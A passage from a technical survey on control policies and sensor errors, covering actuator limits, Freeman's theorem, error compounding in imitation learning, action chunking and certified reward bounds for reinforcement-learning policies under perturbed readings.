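The steeper policy relies on an actuator that can deliver any action, however large. Real valves and motors have limits, and once an unstable plant has moved too far, no policy can bring it back, however smooth the policy or accurate its sensor. Suppose x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1. At x = 10 the plant drifts outwards by 1 per step, which is the most the actuator can remove. Beyond 10, the excess over 10 grows by at least 10% per step even at full action, so a start of 10.1 leads to at least 21.7 after 50 steps.

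A sensor error can push the state past this point even if it starts exactly on target. Suppose the policy is u = −0.11y, cut off at the actuator's limits, and the sensor reads a constant 1 too low. The state then follows x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + 0.11, rises toward 11, and passes 10 after 239 steps. Repairing the sensor at that moment is too late to bring the state back. The certified action change for this policy is 0.11. With u = −0.5y and the same limits and sensor error, the certified action change is larger, at 0.5, but the state never exceeds 1.25.

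In the previous section, a policy that reacted too weakly let the unstable linear plant deviate further, but the state returned once the error stopped. If the actuator is limited, the state may never return, even after the error stops.

### Freeman's theorem

Both plants in the main examples have a better policy, −2y for the first and −2y³ − y for the second. These two examples don't establish that every plant that some policy can stabilise also has a policy that tolerates small errors.

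For errors in carrying out the command, Sontag's 1989 theorem justifies the hope if the action enters the plant linearly. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, illustrates this with the plant ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u. The policy u = −2x/(x² + 1) gives the loop ẋ = −x. With an error e in the delivered action, the loop is ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)e, and a constant e of 0.1 sends every start above 9.9 to infinity in finite time. Adding −x to the policy changes the loop to

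ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)e.

The cubic term now outweighs the disturbance at large x, so the loop is input-to-state stable with respect to e.

Randy Freeman proved in 1995 that no similar theorem holds for sensor errors. As Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, state the result, it concerns policies that are

- continuous, so that the action does not jump as the reading varies,
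- time-invariant, so that the rule never changes, and
- memoryless, so that the action depends only on the present reading.

Freeman constructed a plant with two states, both measured, that a continuous, time-invariant, memoryless policy can stabilise from every initial state when the sensor is exact. But under any such policy, arbitrarily small sensor errors can send the state to infinity in finite time. A trained feedforward ReLU network with frozen weights is such a policy, so the theorem applies to it regardless of its Lipschitz constant or how it was trained.

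Sanfelice and Teel write the plant in coordinates that make the difficulty visible. With a and b for the two states in these coordinates,

ȧ = −a,
ḃ = (a² + b²)b + u.

The first state, a, decays by itself. The second, b, diverges unless the action opposes it, and the policy u = −(a² + b²)b − b does so if it receives the exact values of a and b. But the sensor measures the point (a, b) rotated about the origin by a² + b² radians.

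At a distance of 100, moving a measured point outwards by 0.016 adds half a turn to this angle. Two measured points 0.016 apart can therefore belong to states where b has opposite signs, and a sensor error of 0.008 can make them look the same. A memoryless policy then takes the same action in both states, although one needs a push up and the other a push down. The further out the states are, the smaller the error needed to make them look the same.

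A controller with memory can resolve the confusion by acting and observing the result. Nešić and Sontag (1998), in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with positive outputs*, study a simpler problem with the same difficulty, a linear plant whose sensor measures the size of an output but not its sign. An example is a water tank whose level changes only when the controller adds or removes water, with a gauge that shows how far the level is from its target but not in which direction. If the gauge shows 5 cm, the level is 5 cm too high or 5 cm too low. After the controller adds 10 cm of water, the level is either 15 cm or 5 cm above the target. The next reading shows which, so the controller can remove the right amount. If the gauge is off by less than 5 cm each time, the final level is wrong only by the error in the second reading.

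Nešić and Sontag turn this idea into a repeating cycle of four stages and prove that the long-run deviation is at most a constant times the sensor error. They also report that Freeman later found a time-varying controller that makes his own plant input-to-state stable with respect to sensor error. Sanfelice and Teel's controller for the same plant uses memory to choose between two modes that push in opposite directions. It changes mode when the measured distance has doubled since the last switch, because it is then probably pushing the wrong way. The controller does not require the size of the sensor error as an input, and its bound is the input-to-state stability bound plus a constant that the designer can make as small as desired.

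The failure does not depend on the spiral in Freeman's plant. *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (1999) gives counterexamples with a single state. It also proves that if a continuous, time-invariant policy stabilises a single-state plant in which the action enters linearly, a continuous, time-periodic policy can make that plant input-to-state stable with respect to sensor error. Some other plants do not need a time-varying policy. Jiang and Hill, for instance, work on designs that handle bounded measurement errors in plants with a chain-like structure called strict-feedback form.

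### Staying inside a bounded region

An engineer may reply that no real plant operates at every state, and that a policy for a tank, for example, only has to work below the rim. Sanfelice and Teel describe a general result that supports this. If the plant and the policy are continuous and the nominal loop is stable from every starting state, then for each bounded set of starting states there is some positive error size below which every run from that set stays bounded. The result applies even to Freeman's plant, because the starting states from which a small error is dangerous move further out as the error shrinks.

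The result guarantees that a tolerable error size exists, but not that a particular sensor meets it. When starting at a distance of up to R, the loop with the weakening pull tolerates errors up to about 1/R, and the loop with the cubic plant tolerates errors up to about 1/(3R). For starts up to 100, the sensor must be accurate to about 0.01 in the first loop and 0.0033 in the second. A per-step certificate gives neither figure. Bounds with limited scope also don't always combine into a global one. Angeli, Sontag and Wang give a counterexample in which a semiglobal version of input-to-state stability holds but the global version does not.

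For plants on which no memoryless policy tolerates even small errors, Sontag's *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors* (1999) proves a weaker result. If any controller can stabilise the plant, then for any bounded set of starting states, some controller can bring the plant from that set to near the target despite sufficiently small measurement errors.

A certificate that covers only one region requires a proof that the state never leaves it. For example, take the cubic plant with the policy −y³ − y. On the region from −1 to 1, sensor errors of at most 0.01 change the action by at most 0.0403. At x = 1 the nominal loop moves inwards at a rate of 1, so the disturbed loop moves inwards at a rate of at least 0.9597, and the same holds at −1. The region is therefore invariant, and the certificate applies for all time to every run that starts inside it.

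The argument is sound, though it may seem circular because the certificate holds only while the state is inside, and the state stays inside only because the certificate holds. The certificate also covers the edge, where the state is moving inwards, so the state cannot cross it to leave.

For a controller that acts in discrete steps, one has to check that every state in the region has its next state in the region, under every allowed error. Checking only the edge is not enough, because the state can jump over it. For example, if the region is an interval, a loop could send both endpoints back to the middle but send a state halfway out to a point beyond the edge.

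The check must also include load disturbances. The cubic plant can tolerate a load of up to 0.9597 at the edge, but a constant load of 2 would move the state to about 2, where the computed certificate no longer applies. Actuator limits shrink the possible regions further. On the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) with actions limited to 1, a load of up to 0.5 per step leaves the actuator only 0.5 to oppose the drift, so no policy can guarantee that the state stays within a region that extends beyond 5.

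Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, train a network with memory to imitate a slower controller for a simulated chemical reactor, and clip its actions to the actuator's limits. Their theorem gives input-to-state practical stability, which adds a constant to the two terms of the usual input-to-state stability bound. It assumes, among other things, that every noisy run from the permitted starts stays within the state limits, which is what this check would have to prove. Another procedure has to bring the reactor to a permitted start before the learned controller takes over.

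Xie and colleagues use probabilistic validation to check both the state limits and practical stability, and they claim stability only with high probability. They assume the noise is independent from one step to the next, so their guarantee does not cover a persistent bias or an attacker who picks each error to push the reactor towards its limits.

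## How small action errors compound in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a person or a slower controller, from recordings of the expert's states and actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a function from the recorded states to the recorded actions. The theory of imitation learning is relevant to sensor errors because both involve much the same problem of whether the plant stays near the path it should have followed when every action is nearly right.

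In imitation learning, however, the learner's sensor is exact, and its actions are off because it has learned imperfectly from a limited number of recordings. Researchers also measure the error only at states the expert visited, whereas a per-step certificate can cover any state for which someone computes it.

### Exponential growth on stable plants

Simchowitz and colleagues give the learner n noise-free recordings of the expert, each H steps long. The learner is not given the plant's dynamics, and it cannot experiment on the plant or query the expert. Its training error is the root-mean-square difference between its actions and the expert's at the expert's states, summed over the H steps. Its execution error is the extra cost it incurs when it runs the plant, where the cost at each step is between 0 and 1.

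The plant on its own and the plant controlled by the expert both satisfy the exponential form of incremental input-to-state stability, so the effect of any wrong action fades exponentially. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, even on such plants, a small training error does not guarantee a small execution error for a large class of policies it calls simple. A simple policy has an average action with Lipschitz constant L and a slope that changes at a rate of at most M. Any random noise in its actions has the same distribution at every state.

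The theorem constructs a family of plants and experts for which some algorithm achieves a training error of order n^(−s/k). Here k is the number of inputs to a function that the learner has to estimate, and s describes how smooth that function is. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one plant in the family makes the execution error at least

C₂ · min(1.05ᴴ · n^(−s/k), 1/(ML²)),

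where C₂ depends only on k and s. For H = 100 the growth factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131, and for H = 200 it is about 17,000. Below the cap, making a task 100 steps longer therefore multiplies the lower bound by 131. If the training error falls as 1/√n, cancelling that increase takes about 17,000 times as many recordings.

The cap is the second term in the minimum. If n^(−s/k) is 0.001 and L = M = 1, the bound stops growing after 142 steps, and if L = M = 2, after 99. A smaller Lipschitz constant, which would tighten an action certificate, raises the cap. (A ReLU network's slope jumps, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.)

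The result is a worst case over the family, so it does not imply that errors compound on every stable plant. A companion theorem shows that, on the worst plant, the large errors occur with a probability that does not shrink as H grows, so they are not confined to rare runs.

### Two plants and two policies

The proof starts from the pair of stable linear plants described earlier (Lemma 2.2 in the paper), where each policy keeps its own plant stable but destabilises the other. Each plant has two states and follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), with the policy u = Kx. The matrices are written with a parameter μ, which the proof sets to 1/4. The table gives them for that value, with semicolons separating rows.

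| Pair | Plant, A | Policy, K | Closed loop, A + K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25, 0.375; −0.375, 0.5 | −1.25, −0.375; 0.375, 0 | 0, 0; 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.9375, 0.375; 0, 0.5 | 0.9375, −0.375; 0, 0 | 0, 0; 0, 0.5 |

With its own policy, either plant removes any offset in the first coordinate in one step and halves the second coordinate at every step. Swapping the policies gives

- plant 1 with policy 2: 2.1875, 0; −0.375, 0.5
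- plant 2 with policy 1: −2.1875, 0; 0.375, 0.5

so the first coordinate more than doubles in size at every step. An offset of 0.001 reaches 2.5 after 10 steps.

An action certificate cannot detect the swap, because each policy's certificate is the same on both plants. In the maximum norm, a sensor error of ε changes policy 1's action by at most 1.625ε and policy 2's by at most 1.3125ε. Policy 2 has the smaller certificate, but it is the one that destabilises the loop on plant 1.

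The learner cannot detect it either if the first coordinate is zero in all the expert's recordings. On such states the two plants move identically and the two experts act identically, so the recordings determine only the second column of K. If the learner chooses a for the top entry of the first column, the loop multiplies the first coordinate by 1.25 + a on plant 1 and by a − 0.9375 on plant 2. These two numbers differ by 2.1875, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.09 or more.

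Choosing a = 0 does not avoid the problem, because it leaves a factor of 1.25 on plant 1. That plant is stable only because its two coordinates are coupled, and the correctly copied part of the learner's policy cancels that coupling. A policy that always outputs zero would be safe on both plants, but it would not imitate the expert, whose action is −0.375x₂ when the second coordinate is x₂.

A learner could easily copy a linear expert exactly, so the full construction adds a source of small errors. Half of the recordings start in a separate region, where the expert's action is a nonlinear function that the learner can only approximate. From there, the expert reaches the origin in one step, but the learner lands slightly off in the first coordinate. The learner's feedback then amplifies this offset.

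### What the restriction to simple policies excludes

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the role of the restriction with a one-state plant of unknown sign, either x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) or x(t+1) = −1.1x(t) + u(t). Under any linear policy with a fixed slope, the state grows by at least 10% per step on one of the two. A policy that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x brings the state to zero within two steps on both. At worst, the first action has the wrong sign and the state's magnitude grows by a factor of 2.2 before the second action brings it to zero.

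A policy can also choose between these two actions at random, or infer the sign from the plant's first response. The theorem does not cover any of these three policies, because each depends on time, has state-dependent noise, or has memory.

None of this helps in general if the plant is unstable without control. For such plants, Theorem 4 gives a growth factor of 2ᴴ, again up to a cap. The factor passes 1,000 after 10 steps. The theorem covers every policy, including random ones and ones with memory.

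The positive result, Lemma 2.1, requires stability of the loop that the learned policy itself forms with the true plant. If that loop satisfies the exponential stability bound with constants C and ρ, then

execution error ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × training error,

with the training error now an average of absolute rather than squared differences. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 0.5 the factor is 25, however long the task. The expert's loop being stable is no substitute for this condition, as the swapped policies show. Without knowing the plant, the learner has no direct way to check it.

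### Action chunking

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested the construction in simulation, with four states and μ = 1/8. They trained policies on 8,192 recordings and ran them for up to 32 steps, measuring the largest offset in the first coordinate, where the expert stays at zero. Under behaviour cloning with an ordinary network, the offset compounded. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell while the offset in execution rose, so monitoring only the held-out error would not have revealed that the policy was getting worse.

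Random actions did better than every learned policy in the long run. They caused larger offsets at first, but these faded because the plant is stable on its own. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random value, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. It improved further with action chunking, which meant producing 4 or 8 actions at a time and carrying them all out before reading the state again, and the exponential growth disappeared.

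Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* why action chunking limits compounding errors. The policy gets no feedback within a chunk, so it cannot react to the offset it has caused, and the offset fades if the plant is stable. Replaying recorded actions on a disturbed plant also removes the feedback.

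The matrices above show how long a chunk has to be. Suppose a policy computes its actions for plant 1 but is run on plant 2. When the first coordinate is 0.001, the policy's usual correction has the wrong sign and turns the offset into −0.0022. On plant 1 the same correction would have brought the offset to zero, so the policy applies no further action for the rest of the chunk. Plant 2 then shrinks the offset by about 6% per step, and about 0.00035 remains when the policy reads the state again after 30 steps. If the policy had read the state and corrected at every step, the offset would have passed 10 million by then.

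Chunks must be at least 14 steps long for the offset to shrink from one reading to the next. In general, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the policy's Lipschitz constant and the stability constant C, divided by log(1/ρ). Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that long enough chunks make the true loop incrementally stable if the plant is incrementally stable on its own and the policy stabilises the plant it assumes, even if the assumed plant does not resemble the true one. The execution error, which they measure as squared distance from the expert's run, is then at most the squared training error times a constant that does not depend on the task's length.

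The experiments separate the effect of predicting more actions from the effect of executing more of them without feedback. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks drastically improved the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. The arm's low-level controller tracks commanded positions, which makes the system the policy controls stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

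Chunking also removes feedback that may be needed to correct other disturbances. If rain adds 1 cm per step to the draining tank, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), a policy that starts on target and plans no action for 30 steps lets the level rise to 9.6 cm above target. The policy u = −0.5y, with an exact reading at every step, keeps the level less than 1.7 cm above target.

### Showing the learner how the expert recovers

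For plants that are unstable on their own, the expert's demonstrations have to be recorded differently. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions before the plant carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the plant off the expert's usual path, so the recordings include the expert's corrections.

A single push would be enough to tell the two matrix plants apart. When the first coordinate is 0.01, the expert for plant 1 responds with −0.0125 in that coordinate and the expert for plant 2 with about +0.0094. Random noise works without being tuned to the plant because it moves the state furthest in the directions that the learner's action errors would also move it.

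The theorem for this method assumes a smooth plant, smooth policies and an incrementally stable expert loop. If half of the recordings are noisy and half are clean, the squared execution error is at most proportional to the task length times the squared training error. The clean half is necessary because noisy recordings may never include the expert's exact path, and an error can then provably remain however many recordings there are. In the simulated robot tasks, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, an older method that repeatedly asks the expert what it would do in the states the learner reached.

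Theorem 5 of Simchowitz and colleagues gives a similar result without added noise. If the expert's states are already spread out widely enough, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth even on an unstable plant.

### Where the stability condition came from

Earlier work also used incremental stability to relate action errors to trajectories. Tu and colleagues start from the bound that holds without any stability assumption, in which the distance between two runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. They then give an example in which this growth occurs even though the training error is zero.

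In the example, two coordinates of the plant double at every step without control, and the expert sends both to zero immediately. Each run starts with an offset in only one coordinate, which is the second with probability 1/m, where m is the number of recordings. There is about a 37% chance that no recording starts with an offset in the second coordinate. A policy that ignores that coordinate then fits the data perfectly, but on a run that starts there, the state doubles at every step. Averaged over starts, that policy's accumulated action error over T steps is at least 4(2ᵀ − 1)/m, or about 4,200 for 1,000 recordings and 20 steps.

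Tu and colleagues therefore restrict the learner to policies whose own loop is incrementally stable, which excludes that policy. For contracting loops, the number of recordings their theorem requires does not grow with task length. The restriction is hard to enforce on a neural network, and in experiments they replace it with a penalty or omit it. On a simulated plant with ten states and 250 recordings, the penalty reduced the median final distance from the expert from 0.335 to 0.149 when the expert's loop was most stable, and from 2.067 to 1.899 when it was least stable. The second difference is within the variation between trials.

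*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the restriction on the learner and assumes only that the expert's loop is incrementally stable. It treats the difference between the learner's action and the expert's as a disturbance to that loop. Suppose the loop turns action errors of at most s into deviations of at most 10s. The learner then stays within 1 cm of the expert's path if it matches the expert's actions to within 0.1 cm at every state within 1 cm of that path.

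Matching them only on the path would not be enough, because the learner leaves the path after its first error. At each step, if the learner has stayed within 1 cm of the path so far, its action errors have all been at most 0.1 cm, so its next state is also within 1 cm.

The recordings contain only states on the path, so TaSIL also trains the learner to match the expert's derivatives there, meaning how the expert's action would change if the state were slightly different. First derivatives are enough for a loop whose gain is a constant, as here, provided that the policies are smooth and the match is close. In the matrix example, these derivatives are the entries of K, including the missing first column. The method needs an expert that can supply the derivatives, or at least its actions at neighbouring states, and recordings alone may not be enough to estimate them.

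### From learning errors to sensor errors

TaSIL's argument applies almost unchanged to a faulty sensor. The expert is the policy with an exact sensor, and the learner is the same policy with the faulty one. Wherever the certificate applies, their actions at the same state differ by at most the certified amount U. If the loop with the exact sensor is incrementally stable and the certificate covers a wide enough band around its path, the two runs stay close.

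The sensor problem is easier in this respect, because a certificate can cover the states that the disturbed plant actually reaches, and it bounds the worst error rather than the average. However, more recordings can reduce learning error but not sensor error.

The factor of 1.05ᴴ is not a prediction about sensor errors, because it depends on the learner not knowing the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the plant could consider only policies that stabilise it. Likewise, an engineer with a fixed policy and a good model can calculate A + K for the matrix plants and reject the wrong pairing before any sensor fails. If the loop with an exact sensor has the exponential stability property, bounded sensor errors cannot cause exponential growth in it.

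Neither the learner nor an engineer who has not been told which of the two plants the policy will control can identify it from the policy's certificate or from recordings with a first coordinate of zero. The certificate is the same for both plants, and the plants behave identically on every such recording.

Load disturbances and errors in the plant model need separate treatment even when the imitation is good. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) uses TaSIL only against the drift caused by imperfect imitation. A second, adaptive controller beneath the learned policy counteracts disturbances and model errors, to keep the real plant close to the model that TaSIL's bound relies on. Both controllers receive the true state in the paper's equations, so sensor error would require an additional term.

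## Certificates on total reward

A total-reward certificate is a proved lower bound on the reward a policy collects over an episode (one run of the plant) while an adversary perturbs the policy's readings. It falls between a bound on each action and a bound on the plant's state. It accounts for feedback, because the reward depends on every state the plant passes through. But it bounds only one number summarizing the run, and a separate argument must connect that number to the plant's limits.

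### Reward, discounting and value

If r(t) is the reward at step t, the discounted total is r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The value V(s) of a state s is the average of this total over runs that start at s. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead counts 0.7% as much.

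If every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, every value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, two values can therefore differ by at most 200Rmax.

For a small plant with known dynamics, one can compute the worst value exactly. In their 2020 paper on perturbed readings, Zhang and colleagues start from any guess at the values and repeatedly replace each state's value with the lowest one that an allowed reading could cause, given the current guesses for the states that follow. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

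They also show that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem, so it has a best rule that depends only on the current state. An adversary that remembers the past or changes its rule over time therefore cannot reduce the discounted reward further than one that follows this rule.

### From action probabilities to value

For larger plants, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that needs no model of the plant. Their Theorem 5 applies to policies that choose actions at random. It measures the effect of a wrong reading by total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If a policy opens a valve with probability 0.70 given the exact reading and 0.72 given a wrong one, and otherwise leaves it shut, the distance is 0.02.

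Let D be the largest such distance over all states and all allowed readings, and let Ṽ(s) be the value under the worst adversary. Then at every state

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]Rmax.

This step from a change in single actions to a long-run outcome is valid, unlike the one in the mistaken argument about the draining tank, and it does not require a stable loop.

The size of α follows from bounding the reward lost at each step. The action taken at one step can change the discounted reward from then on by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). A wrong reading changes the action probabilities by at most D, so it reduces that reward by at most 2RmaxD/(1 − γ). If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most 2RmaxD/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000RmaxD at γ = 0.99. The printed α is 19,802Rmax, about 1% too small, because the proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term, but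 this error makes no practical difference.

Values can never differ by more than 200Rmax, so the theorem adds information only if D is below about 0.010. A policy whose action probabilities shift by two percentage points, as in the valve example, is outside this range.

The theorem's bound could not be much smaller and still hold for every plant. Suppose a plant earns Rmax at every step until one particular action trips it, and −Rmax at every step from then on. The policy never takes that action when the readings are exact, but takes it with probability 0.001 per step when they are wrong. The loss is then 18.2Rmax, and the theorem's bound is 19.8Rmax. A tank recovers from a single wrong action, so its true loss would be far smaller, but α is the same for both plants because it depends only on γ and Rmax.

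### Gaussian and deterministic policies

Many policies for continuous actions output an average action and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a wrong reading shifts the average by a small amount d, the total-variation distance between the original and shifted action distributions is about 0.4d/σ. At γ = 0.99, the theorem is informative only if d is below about 2.5% of σ.

With the tank policy u = −0.5y, a sensor error of 1 cm shifts the action by 0.5 cm. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 20 cm per step, and the level would then vary with a standard deviation of about 23 cm. Without added noise, the same sensor error can move the level by at most 1 cm. For the Hopper robot, even the average certified action change of 0.050 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2, on actions that range from −1 to 1.

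The theorem and the paper's separate result for Gaussian policies define distance differently. The theorem's proof uses the standard definition, in which the distance is at most 1. The Gaussian result uses a distance twice as large, about 0.8d/σ. Combining the two as printed still gives a valid bound, but it is twice as large as necessary, and the permitted shift falls to about 1.3% of the noise.

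The theorem gives no useful bound for a deterministic policy with continuous actions. Any two different actions, however close, give distributions that do not overlap, so their distance is 1 and the bound is 99 times the largest possible loss. Zhang and colleagues call the distance "malformed" in this case and add noise to the actions to make it usable. For a deep Q-network, the distance is either 0 or 1. It is 0 at every state only if no allowed reading ever changes the action, in which case no reward is lost and the theorem is not needed. Zhang and colleagues use the result mainly to justify penalising action changes in training, and do not compute certified rewards from it.

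### Policy smoothing

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each reading before it reaches the network, in both training and use. The squares of all the adversary's errors in an episode may add up to at most B², where B is the adversary's budget. The adversary can distribute these errors unevenly over the episode, for example by attacking a Pong player only when the ball nears the paddle. It can also adapt each error to everything that has happened so far, including the noise in earlier readings.

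The method, called randomized smoothing, comes from image classification. Adding Gaussian noise to a clean image and to an altered one produces two distributions of equal width whose centres are at most B apart. Because the distributions overlap, an outcome that is very likely under one cannot be very unlikely under the other. This argument assumes that the adversary chooses the alteration before seeing the noise.

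In a control loop, the adversary can choose the second error after seeing the first action, which partly reveals the noise in the first reading. If the second error depends on that noise, the joint distribution of the two perturbed readings is no longer a shifted copy of the original distribution, and the proof for images fails.

Kumar and colleagues repair the overlap argument by first showing that an adversary gains nothing from making random choices. The noise is equally wide in all directions, so only the total size of the errors affects the worst case. Working backwards from the last time step, they then replace the adversary with one that puts its whole budget into a single number in the first reading, without changing the worst-case probability. This adversary cannot adapt to anything, so the overlap argument applies again.

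Suppose that some outcome of the run, such as a total reward of at least 150, has probability at least p when there is no adversary. Under every adversary with budget B, its probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 at B = σ, 0.63 at B = 2σ and 0.25 at B = 3σ.

To bound the average reward, one runs the smoothed policy many times without an adversary and estimates how often the reward exceeds each level. Applying the formula to each level and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the average reward under attack. Kumar and colleagues use 10,000 episodes per task, and their bounds hold with 95% confidence.

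Kumar and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), and the video games Freeway and Pong. On Cartpole and a one-round version of Pong, the certified average reward for the smoothed policy was higher than the average reward an ordinary policy achieved under attack. An attack on the smoothed policies did much less harm than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the certificates are loose or the attack was weak.

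The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The formula must hold even for a plant in which one early error spoils all later rewards, but an error in one round of Pong barely affects the next. The budget an attacker needs to lower the average score grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the amount of noise the player can tolerate does not.

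### When the sensor error never stops

The same difficulty arises when one sensor has a constant error of ε. Over T steps, this error uses a budget of ε√T, so the certificate weakens as the run gets longer.

In this example, the tank uses u = −0.5y, its gauge reads 1 cm too high, and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm. With an unbiased gauge, the smoothed policy keeps the level within 30 cm of the target throughout each of the runs below with probability at least 0.99. The table shows how much of that probability remains with the biased gauge, according to the formula.

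| Length of run (steps) | Budget B (cm) | Certified probability of staying within 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 900 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 1,440 | 38 | 0.07 |

If the controller reads the gauge once a minute, the certificate is almost useless after a day. The tank's equation gives a much better bound. With the same smoothing noise, a sensor error of at most 1 cm can move the level by at most 1 cm, so the level stays within 31 cm with probability at least 0.99 in every row.

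The smoothing noise itself makes the level vary with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, several times the displacement that the faulty gauge could cause.

### CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes the adversary can add an error of up to ε at every step, which is closer to the usual assumption about sensors. It gives three kinds of lower bound on a deep Q-network's reward over H steps.

One of them limits the average reward of a policy with noisy readings. It subtracts

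√(2/π) · (Jmax − Jmin) · ε√H/σ

from the average without an adversary, where Jmax and Jmin are the largest and smallest possible total rewards. Once ε√H exceeds about 1.25σ, the result is never above Jmin and the bound is empty.

Another certificate bounds a percentile of the reward, and it is much tighter in the experiments. The median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack if ε√H = σ, and at least the 2nd percentile if ε√H = 2σ. Kumar and colleagues prove the same formula for a budget of B = ε√H, so it also holds against an adversary that adapts its errors during the run.

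The remaining bound applies to every run from a given start, but only if the plant is deterministic. For this bound, the policy averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the reading and takes the action with the highest average. The averaging limits how quickly these values can change with the reading, so the margin between the best action and the runner-up gives a certified radius. Any error in the reading smaller than this radius leaves the action unchanged.

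Suppose a run has three steps, with certified radii of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. If ε = 0.05, no action can change, and the reward is certain. If ε = 0.2, the action at the second step may change, so the algorithm also simulates the run with the runner-up action at that step. It computes new radii at the states this run reaches and branches again wherever an action might change. The certified bound is the lowest reward at the end of any branch. The algorithm uses further radii to check whether actions ranked third or lower are also possible.

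This is a workable version of the enumeration that Zhang and colleagues considered in their appendix, but it can still grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by discarding branches that cannot lower the minimum and storing results for states that recur. For Freeway, the certified reward equals the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of error sizes. For Pong, the method certifies a reward above zero only for small errors and little smoothing.

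The search allows the error to continue at every step, but its bound has no factor of √H. This is because the simulator computes what the plant does after a wrong action, which the general formula does not include.

### Later reward certificates

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate reward levels of policy smoothing with a single optimisation. It bounds how far an adversary can shift the probability distribution over whole runs, then searches for the lowest average reward of any distribution within that bound. The approach extends to adversaries whose budget limits the sum of the absolute errors, and to adversaries that replace a limited number of actions.

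Mu and colleagues report higher certified rewards than policy smoothing on Cartpole and Freeway, especially for large budgets. For the original budget, a genuine improvement has to come from smaller losses in estimating the reward distribution from a finite number of runs, because the worst-case formula cannot be improved. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which their formula is exact for one reward level, and with a suitable choice of rewards it is exact for every level at once. Therefore, no valid method that uses only σ, B and the distribution of rewards can guarantee a higher average.

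Training can also raise the certified reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports that, with policy smoothing, the certified average reward falls rapidly to zero as the budget grows, and even for small budgets it is well below what the same policy earns without noise. Its method trains a Q-network to widen the margin between its best action and the others, and it certifies up to twice the average reward that earlier training methods do.

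Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, observe that existing methods mainly certify the average, which treats a policy with steady results and one with rare disasters alike. They certify a quantity that also penalises variation. For a total reward X and a negative number β, it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

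which for small β is roughly the average of X minus |β|/2 times its variance. In their experiments on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training with a moderate penalty on variation generally raised the certified bounds, particularly for large budgets. Too strong a penalty made the policies overcautious and lowered the bounds again.

### What a reward bound implies about the state

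Suppose the reward at each step is −|x|, where x is the level's deviation from the target in centimetres, and the tank's rim is 30 cm above the target. A run of 1,000 steps with the level always 1 cm off scores −1,000. A run of the same length with the level exact except for 20 steps at 40 cm above the target scores −800, although the tank would have overflowed. Both runs satisfy a certificate that the total reward is at least −1,000, so the certificate does not rule out an overflow.

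Discounting gives late excursions almost no weight in the total reward. At γ = 0.99, a level of 40 cm at step 500 reduces the discounted total by 0.26, less than a 1 cm offset at the start does.

The average reward over episodes can also be high even if a few episodes fail badly. If 99 runs in 100 score 200 and the other scores 0, the average is 198. The quantity that Li and colleagues certify is more useful because it also limits the probability of a bad episode. If its certified value is c, the probability of a reward below c − k is at most exp(−|β|k). With β = −0.1 and c = 180, a reward below 130 has a probability of at most 0.7%. But this bound still applies only to the total reward, which was good even in the run that overflowed the tank.

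A better choice is a reward that counts the steps the system spends within its limits. In Cartpole, for example, the policy earns 1 for each step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps. The total reward is therefore at least 150 exactly when the system stays within its limits for at least 150 steps.

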